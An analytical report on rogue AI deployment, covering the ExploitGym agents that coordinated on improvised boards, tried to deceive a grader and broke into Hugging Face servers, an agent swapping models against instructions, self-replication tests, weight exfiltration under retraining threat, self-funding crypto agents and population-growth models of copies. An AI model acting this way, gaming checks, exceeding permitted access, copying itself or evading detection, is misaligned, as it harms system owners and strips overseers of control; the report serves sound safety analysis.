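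According to Wiblin, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to run GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that the task required GPT-3.5 but noted that the automatic check would examine only the output. It searched online, found somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead. METR's executive summary does not include this episode, so the details rest on Wiblin's account. If they are right, the agent got around a spending limit by disobeying an instruction, but it used only what the free model's owner had offered.

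Wiblin argues that shortages like this are the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Developers usually give agents a limited compute budget, and an agent that finds more is more likely to finish its task and win approval. This is a reasonable inference from how training works, but nobody has yet published a case in which an agent ran out of compute and then began using a hidden set of machines.

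METR disclosed limits on its independence beyond the companies' rights to redact information and withdraw silently. It flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with them. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements. The report is therefore more reliable about what agents could do than about which company was most exposed.

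METR tentatively plans a second assessment in late 2026, which would test its forecast about more robust rogue deployments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The third case began in July 2026 as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days.

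Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board the agents improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be mentioned there as a solved one.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened next. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the message and answered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

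The agents did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the flags without exploiting the programs. But they had read the academic paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would inspect their records and disqualify any improperly obtained flags. They spent days on ways to deceive this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the grading worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could determine, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

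On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and less than 13 hours after starting they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to reach the internet. They stored files in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI did not name.

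They had therefore taken computing power on other people's machines without the owners' consent. They used these machines to run commands, move data and gain further access. In the events the two reports describe, the agents did not earn money, hold funds, buy compute or copy the model's weights to an outside machine. The models still ran on OpenAI's hardware and at its expense, so OpenAI could end their work by stopping the runs. The agents had extensive access to Hugging Face but, unlike a self-funding agent, still depended on their developer.

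Agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in the package service in May, when some of their tasks needed files they could not reach. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and brought it down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day. OpenAI wrote that its incident-response leaders had not recognised at the time that the agents' communication was significant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

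OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its systems. Agents running on a different unreleased model had found keys left behind by the earlier ones and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

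The clean-up took longer than the attack. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

This bears on METR's judgement about robustness. People had launched the agents, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, although nobody had authorised what they went on to do. They also did not survive a determined effort to shut them down. But the message board returned two days after OpenAI erased it, and a different model later recovered administrator access from files that earlier agents had left. Both could happen without a plan for survival because useful files remained where the next agents could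 find them, and some of those agents had learned during training to look there.

Some parts of the agents' conduct have been checked better than others. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined around 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found its analysis often unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts also contained command records that agents had forged in small experiments.

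OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The outside investigation therefore supports the account of the message board and the agents' reasons, but the explanation of how the behaviour arose in training comes only from OpenAI.

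Thezvi reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic, like OpenAI, found that its models had hacked real targets during cybersecurity tests.

### A drive for resources, a shortcut or an accident

ROME's cryptocurrency mining is the hardest of these cases to explain as a shortcut, because it did not help the agent complete its tasks. The developers called the mining an "instrumental" side effect of training, which implies that it was a means to some end, but they did not identify that end. If the agent had a drive for resources, it should have tried to keep or spend the proceeds, and there is no record that it did.

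The more modest explanation is that the mining was an accident of training. If the automatic check looked only at results, the agent could have been rewarded for mining merely because it also succeeded at its task. That would explain why the mining persisted, but not how it started. The team could narrow the possibilities by publishing log data showing whether mining became more common as training went on and who controlled the wallet.

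The incidents that METR collected look much more like shortcuts than attempts to accumulate resources. The agents' actions usually helped them finish a hard task or appear to finish it. The agent with the empty account looked for one replacement model and stopped when it had one. An agent with a drive for resources would have had reason to collect more than the task required.

The agents first attacked Hugging Face to look for a shortcut, and their interest in the attack largely depended on how useful it was. One leading coordinator had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it was supposed to break into. Wijk and colleagues report that the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

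Training had made such shortcuts more likely. OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run and found that the model probed systems outside its task more often as the run went on. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. The model had also learned to cooperate with other agents through an official channel, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over to channels the agents improvised.

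Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit the idea that they were taking shortcuts on their own tasks. Agents with little budget left ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of success, sometimes under pressure from others. They also built shared tools and gained internet access and administrator rights that would have been useful for almost any task. This is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and it happened without any agent valuing resources for their own sake.

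OpenAI's follow-up experiments indicate that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. In preliminary tests, the model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI gives to customers. A tendency that changes this much with the instructions looks more like a habit or a tactic than a fixed drive. But agents in ExploitGym also had clear instructions to use only the intended weakness, and they discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it.

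The best evidence for a lasting drive would be an agent that kept acquiring access after it finished its task, or after the access stopped being useful. The July records are not a good test of this because most of the agents stopped running before they could submit an answer.

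## Copying itself and paying its own way

The agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's hardware. To keep operating after its developer ends a run, an agent would need a working copy of itself on a machine the developer doesn't control and a way to pay for that machine. Laboratory tests have produced considerable evidence about copying. There is less evidence about paying, and it comes mostly from speculative markets and simulations.

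### What the agent has to copy

An agent can copy both its model and its harness to a new machine, or copy only the harness and keep using a model that some company hosts.

A large model's weights take up a lot of storage. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion weights. Its files total about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per weight. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer them in 119 × 8 = 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes.

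Hardware is the bigger obstacle. This model needs two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and few servers on the internet have anything comparable. A smaller model from the same developer, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single A100, an older chip. Air and colleagues think it could also run on the best consumer graphics cards.

A harness is a small piece of ordinary software. A copy can run on a cheap server without special chips, because it sends each request over the internet to the company that hosts the model and acts on the answer. Copies are easy to set up but depend on that company, which can stop every copy using an account by closing it. The company may also notice what the copies are doing, since all their requests pass through its computers.

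A copy with its own weights doesn't need such an account. Only the server's owner, or someone who can give the owner orders or cut off the power, can stop it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it. If the weights are secret, the agent must first get the files out of the developer's systems, and someone might notice such a large transfer.

An agent built on a secret model could also copy itself without its weights, by connecting its harness to an open-weight model. The copy would keep the agent's instructions and stored notes but run on a different and probably weaker model. Whether the copy keeps doing the same things would matter more to people trying to stop it than whether it counts as the same agent.

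### Tests with instructions to replicate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench in 2025. The benchmark divides replication into 20 families of tasks, such as buying compute from a cloud provider or passing identity checks at a financial service. Models received each task separately, so their scores measure their ability to do the tasks, not their inclination to replicate.

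Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The scoring was generous because it measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts would score about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

Models improved quickly on these tasks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and compute and were weaker at installing a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it.

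In a real attempt, an agent would have to complete these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it. AISI also warned that its tasks are simplified and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They gave each agent a single prompt with instructions to break into another server and set up a working model and harness there. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

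| Model | Release | Working copies, all runs | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 59 | 33% |

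The headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it raises the rates for some models considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those refusals, it produced a working copy in only 15% of attempts. Refusals offer less protection with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

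Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the target instead. They could break into an easy target and set up a large model there, but to escape, they would also have to obtain their own weights.

The older models mostly failed after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights onto the machine in eight and produced a working copy in two. Claude Opus 4.6 moved the weights in all 35 runs in which it gained control. The installation stage, where AISI had found models weak in 2025, was therefore much less of a barrier by early 2026.

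Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from its first machine to three others in succession, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and the researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working. This shows that a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again without refusals. If those rates multiply, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three steps.

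The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had one simple weakness, no defences, suitable chips, and login details that real websites rarely expose. The prompt also told the agent where to find each target. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with the right chips would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this at scale.

Copying also leaves traces, such as large file transfers and unusual chip activity. Setting up a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but a 2024 industry report cited by Air and colleagues found that the typical company took ten days to detect an intruder. AI companies have the most useful hardware, and they transfer large files routinely, so they would find an extra transfer harder to notice.

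Reviewers disagree about what such tests establish. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, calls the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative". It counts RepliBench, a 2025 study, as weak evidence that AI systems can't replicate autonomously, and another 2025 study, by Xudong Pan's group, as weak evidence that they can. Air and colleagues report that an open-weight model in the Pan study copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine.

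The review's main criticism is that neither study shows replication continuing without human help against realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. Palisade's test partly answers this because the agents had to gain access themselves, but nobody was trying to detect them and they did not pay for anything. It is fair to conclude that current models can copy a model onto a poorly defended machine, but nobody has yet shown that the copies could survive there.

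Companies now give replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer includes it among the capabilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### Tests that left the choice to the model

An agent that can replicate when told to may never try to otherwise. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents would replicate without being told to. They put 21 models to work on a cluster, a group of servers managed together, and tested each model ten times in each of two settings.

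In the load-balancing setting, the agent's own service slowed as requests arrived, and the agent had to restore it. Adding copies is a normal remedy, so the researchers measured overuse, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the job required. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B each restored the service in all ten trials. Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time.

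In the other setting, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service to free resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The results changed sharply:

| Model | Overuse when balancing load | Overuse when facing shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |

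Zhang and colleagues interpret the change as evidence that a threat to a model's survival can bring out aggressive replication. A simpler explanation is that the agent may have been following its instructions to keep its service running. Something else kept removing the copies, and making extra ones is an obvious way to keep the service up. An agent with no tendency to preserve itself might do the same.

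A variation on the load-balancing task is more informative because the researchers forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini did so in two trials, down from nine. According to the paper's discussion, the Claude models in general complied perfectly, but its figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, though never more than the task needed. Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, copied itself in nine out of ten trials despite the ban.

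When the researchers added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two. That difference is too small to show that the threat made it disregard the rule.

The closed models in this study ran on their developers' computers, so the agents copied the service around the model, not its weights. The agents also had permission to manage the cluster. Excessive copying under those conditions looks more like the beginning of a runaway system than a rogue one. The load-balancing test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, also did not tell agents to replicate, but it comes from the same research group, so it provides less independent support.

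Tests under unusual conditions provide stronger evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Models' ability to replicate has risen quickly in tests, but they have shown an inclination to do so mainly when researchers set up conditions that would encourage it.

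### How an agent could fund itself

An agent that breaks into servers can use them only until their owners notice. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a more durable arrangement, in which the agent earns money online, receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet, and spends it on compute and the services it needs to keep working. When it has saved enough, it rents another machine and starts a copy there, which can also earn money.

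Whoever holds the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. A bank normally checks who is behind an account, but a cryptocurrency network checks only the key. If the agent alone holds the key, its creator cannot take the money back. The agent would still need sellers who accept cryptocurrency, and some companies already take it for compute and access to language models.

A self-funding agent on a single server is easy to stop, because the server's owner can shut it down however much money it has. Copies on other servers remove that weakness. According to the paper, the agent can persist only if new copies start faster than people can shut down existing ones.

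The paper also considers who would receive the profits. A parent agent and its offspring might have separate wallets, or they might all share one with the person who launched them. The paper predicts that shared wallets would appear earlier, because creators would want a return. A shared wallet also gives the creator some control, since withdrawing the money would prevent further copies. The early self-funding agents may therefore be businesses with human owners who prefer not to examine closely how they operate.

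Such an agent could keep trading after the people responsible for it have died, as Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. In their scenario, the agent "can only go bankrupt", and anyone who later put money in its wallet could revive it. The paper is speculative design, including a fictional technical standard from 2035, and offers no evidence that this will happen. But it does identify a practical difficulty, since a court order has little effect if nobody alive holds the key.

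### The rent on one server

*Self-Sovereign Agent* expresses the break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour in 2026, so eight would cost $20 to $32. At the lower price, an eight-chip server costs $480 a day (24 × $20). If the agent has its own weights, the rent already covers running the model. Suppose tools, fees and other expenses add $20 a day, for a total of $500.

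If the agent takes on jobs that pay $100 each and satisfies the customer on half of them, each attempt brings in $50 on average, and it must attempt ten jobs a day to break even. If it succeeds on only 2.5% of them, each attempt brings in $2.50, and it must attempt 200 a day. Long before it reached 200, customers would probably have left bad reviews, and the platform might have closed its account.

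To pay for a copy of itself, an agent must earn more than it spends. An agent that earned $600 a day would have $100 left over, so it would take 144 days to save the $14,400 needed to pay a copy's rent for 30 days in advance.

The calculation could be more favourable if several copies shared the rent on a large server, which can usually handle many requests at once, but there would have to be enough paid work for all of them. A smaller model would also cost much less to run. One A100 costs $24 to $48 a day at $1 to $2 an hour, though a weaker model would probably earn less too. An agent that copied only its harness would pay for a hosted model by use. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions one such model, MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations.

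Whether an agent can cover its costs therefore depends on how capable a model its work requires. An agent whose work needs only a small model must earn tens of dollars a day, while one that needs eight data-centre chips must earn hundreds.

### What agents have earned

The evidence that AI agents can support themselves through ordinary paid work is weak. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. In 2025 one of the best agents completed 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard.

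That figure is now a poor guide to what agents can do. Air and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. But completing longer tasks does not necessarily earn an agent more money, because it also has to find customers, satisfy them and get paid. As of April 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent* still reported little evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods. It also noted the lack of a thorough benchmark for both what an agent earned and what it spent.

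In their one example of income, an agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. That would pay for one A100 at the lowest price and leave about $5 a day for everything else, but it would cover only 6% of the rent on the eight-chip server. The example doesn't show whether readers would keep coming once the novelty wore off.

Agents have received much larger sums from speculators. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, a performance-art project by the researcher Andy Ayrey. The project's AI ran an account on the social network X, where it persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, enough to rent the eight-chip server for about 104 days. A cryptocurrency associated with the project later reached a total market value of $1 billion, but that was not money the agent could have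 spent.

Hu and Rong studied Spore.fun, the closest thing so far to a live test of AI agents that earn their own money and copy themselves. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched it in December 2024. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends largely on attention, and promoted it on X. The agent was supposed to pay for its own compute out of the proceeds. If its coin reached a total value of $500,000, the software created an offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

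The agents produced 13 offspring over four further generations (two in the second, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth). By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held about $114,000, enough to rent the eight-chip server for about 237 days.

An agent accumulated enough money to support itself for months, but the conditions limit what this proves. Its income came from people betting on a fashionable coin, and the market for such coins later slumped. The agents reproduced because a programmed rule triggered it, not because they decided to. All of them used the same language model, and the offspring inherited settings rather than separately trained weights.

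People also kept the experiment going. Traders with automated software bought new coins the moment the agents issued them, which drove away other buyers and wiped out one generation. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. Hostile users found they could make an agent repeat insults by sending it the same phrase many times, because it stored every reply it received.

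Each agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps a program's contents and keys secret even from the machine's owner. This made an agent's wallet hard to take over, but the agents still depended on people in other ways. X limits how often an account can post, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative. The developers also kept a kill switch. Hu and Rong relied partly on interviews with the developers and data the developers supplied, so their account is not fully independent.

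*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a network that uses no language model. Its servers share freely licensed videos, hold Bitcoin and rent more servers. Every twelve hours, each server follows fixed rules to decide whether to renew its lease or start a new server. If it is about to run out of money, it sends what remains to the richest server it can find. The researchers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, using no real money.

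In a trial without income, the first server started with the equivalent of €10,000. The network grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last of them expired on day 153. Each server cost €98 for 30 days, so the money paid for about 3,060 days of operation, an average of 93 days per server. One server that never copied itself could have lasted more than eight years on the same amount. Copying protected the network against the loss of any one machine, but it used up the money far sooner.

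With income, the network kept 40 to 80 servers running for 510 simulated days, during which 268 servers started and 190 expired. The researchers set this income at ten times the rent, partly because their simulated payment network lost about half of all transfers. They had not tested a way to earn it from real customers. Storage on the network would cost €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial rate. Customers would need a strong reason to pay that, such as wanting material that ordinary services refuse to host.

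The simulation also tested whether larger reserves of money would help servers survive. Each new server inherited a slightly altered rule for how much to keep in reserve. While income continued, servers with smaller reserves reproduced about 50% faster, and those with larger reserves did not survive any better when it stopped. The pauses in income were short, so a longer one might have reversed the result. When income is plentiful, however, a population can shift towards reckless spending without any server reasoning about it.

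This network was also less independent than it appears. Every server checked a central code repository once a minute and installed any update it found, without verifying who had written it. Anyone who controlled the repository could have changed or stopped the whole network, and the single marketplace that supplied the servers could have cut the network off.

### Stolen access to models

An agent needs to earn very little to break even if somebody else pays for the model. Companies that host models usually identify a paying customer by a secret key, and anyone who obtains the key can send requests at the customer's expense. An agent with such a key would have to pay for little more than a cheap server to run its harness.

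The security company Symantec reported in October 2026 that criminals were running agents on stolen model access. People start these agents and choose their targets, so the agents are not rogue in the sense of having escaped their operators' control. But they do show that an agent can run at someone else's expense without first finding a way to earn money.

An agent can run on a stolen key only while the theft goes unnoticed. A customer who sees an unexpected bill can cancel the key, and the company hosting the model can block the requests. The agent would then need another stolen key, a source of income, or a copy of its own weights on a machine with suitable chips.

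## From one foothold to large scale

A stolen key or a rented server can keep one agent running, but the harm from a single agent would mostly fall on whoever pays for its computing. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and existential when humanity could never regain its full potential. To do harm on either scale, a surviving agent would need many more copies of itself or access to something unusually dangerous.

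### The growth condition

A population of copies grows only if its surplus income founds new copies faster than people remove existing ones. If each copy has a daily surplus s, a new copy costs F to found, and people remove a fraction r of the copies each day, the population's daily growth rate is

s/F − r.

As an invented example, suppose a copy costs $480 a day to run and earns $600, and setting up another costs $2,400. Each copy has $120 a day left over, or 5% of the cost of a new one, so the population grows by 5% a day if nobody removes any copies. It doubles in about 14 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.05), and one copy becomes 1,000 in about 138 days (ln 1,000 ÷ 0.05).

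The formula describes continuous growth, but an agent can only start whole copies. The first copy would have to save for 20 days before it could start a second. If all the copies then pooled their savings, the thousandth would start on about day 150.

Removing 5% of the copies each day would keep the population constant, because each copy would then last 20 days on average, just long enough to earn the money for one replacement.

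The founding cost matters as much as the removal rate. If $2,400 pays for five days' rent in advance, a server company that demanded 30 days' rent would raise the cost to $14,400:

| Copies removed each day | Founding cost of $2,400 | Founding cost of $14,400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles in 14 days | Doubles in 83 days |
| 1% | Doubles in 17 days | Halves in 416 days |
| 4% | Doubles in 69 days | Halves in 22 days |
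| 5% | Holds steady | Halves in 17 days |

A change in billing terms could therefore make a fast-growing population shrink. The income of $600 a day is also optimistic, since nobody has shown an agent steadily earning that much from ordinary work.

### Markets, chips and defenders

The growth rate would fall as the copies competed for the same customers. Suppose customers spend $300,000 a day on the kind of work the agents do. The first 500 copies can earn $600 each, but after that every new copy reduces the income of the others. At 625 copies, each earns $480 and has nothing left over. If people also remove 2% of the copies each day, each copy must earn another $48 to pay for replacements, and the population stops growing at about 568.

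*Self-Sovereign Agent* responds to doubts about income by pointing out that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time. That may be enough for a few copies to survive, but as they multiply, they would saturate a narrow field sooner than a broad one. According to the paper, an agent seeking steady revenue might drift into spam, phishing or other illegal work if it paid better. Crime would give agents more ways to earn money, but it would also give victims and the police a reason to look for them.

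Hardware is another limit, especially for the most capable models. A model with 10 trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 10,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one working copy would need at least 125 chips, or sixteen eight-chip servers. At $480 a day per server, the rent would be $7,680 a day. Smaller models avoid this problem, and Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to bring replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, where containment is much harder. A population might therefore have to choose between a few very capable copies and many weaker ones.

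Defenders can also get better at removing copies. Suppose they remove only 1% of the copies a day at first, and the population grows from one copy to about 37 in 90 days. They then find a pattern in the copies' network traffic and begin removing 10% a day. The population now shrinks by 5% a day and is back to about one copy 72 days later. Identical copies are especially vulnerable because a method that detects one of them will detect the others too.

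The agents could respond by changing their methods. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a cycle in which an agent monitors its profits and account bans, tests a change to its own code, adopts it, and reverses it if the results get worse. According to the same paper, reliable self-modification is still unsolved, and attempts can damage abilities the agent already had.

### When copies work together

These calculations assume that each copy's prospects are no better in a large population than in a small one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine what happens if copies get better at breaking into computers by working together. In their model, N agents make one joint attempt in each time interval to gain access to more resources. It succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new agents for every existing one. The population loses a fraction μ of its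 members over the same interval, so its expected change is

N × [κp(N) − μ].

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work alone, their chance of success does not depend on N, so ten agents and 10,000 agents with the same abilities will either both multiply or both decline. Collaboration makes p(N) rise with N, so a small population may die out while a large population of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

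Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through branching possibilities. Agents that share their discoveries can explore more branches, but each further level of the search costs several times as much as the last. They conclude that doubling the population multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2^−β, where β measures how much collaboration helps. The population at which growth begins is

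N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β),

where p_ref is the success rate in a test with N_ref agents and p_crit is the rate needed to break even.

In one illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, the tested group would shrink, but a population of more than about 463 would grow. The result is extremely sensitive to the assumptions. If defenders removed agents twice as fast, the agents would need a 40% success rate, and by the same formula the critical population would rise to about 1.7 million.

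Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any current population is near the threshold. They make two assumptions that favour growth: resources never run short, and a larger population is no easier to detect. The evidence that larger groups do better comes from different tasks. One study they cite found that the success rate in reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but nobody was trying to stop those agents. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

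A population can also grow by recruiting agents that are already running. Crawley and Tanaka count the July attack as an example, because agents on the message board drew others into it. They propose running larger and larger groups of agents in controlled environments and measuring how the groups' success changes. If success stayed flat as the groups grew, Crawley and Tanaka's threshold would not exist.

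### Copies that diverge

Copies may also stop behaving alike. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a population of 100 small models that competed for a fixed compute budget over 16 generations. A model did well only if it produced many offspring that could themselves develop and reproduce, because the researchers rewarded no other task. Copying errors introduced variation, and some changed how the offspring developed. One widened the model, and another raised its learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

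The experiment shows that selection can act on models that copy themselves, but the researchers supplied the environment and the compute. A much larger agent that copies its finished weights exactly would avoid the experiment's copying errors, but its copies could still diverge through different notes, tools or later training.

Divergence would make a population harder to remove with a single detection method, but could also weaken it. Copies that no longer share instructions may compete for servers, steal from one another's wallets or withhold discoveries. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, less sharing means a smaller β and a higher threshold for growth. Selection would also favour copies that reproduce well, whatever goal the first agent had. *Self-Sovereign Agent* instead assumes that agents keep the goals their developers gave them.

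### Against developers with far more hardware

Even a population that overcame these limits would start far behind the companies that build AI legitimately, and those companies are growing too. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is about 0.33% growth a day. A population growing more slowly would fall further behind, even as its numbers rose.

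The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and estimates that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. The 1,000 copies in the invented example would have a combined surplus of $120,000 a day. If they founded no more copies and saved all of it, they would need almost 23 years to save enough for a $1 billion training run.

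The 1,000 copies would also have much less capacity to run models than OpenAI has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If each copy occupied a server producing 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, together they would generate roughly 1% to 9% of that number. Their tokens would probably also come from a weaker model.

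A rogue population could be tiny compared with the number of models OpenAI could run and still do far more work than the investigators trying to find it. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, which implies that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. By the same conversion, even the lower figure for the rogue population is equivalent to about 170,000 researchers. The conversion assumes that models are as good as expert researchers, and current models are not that good at everything.

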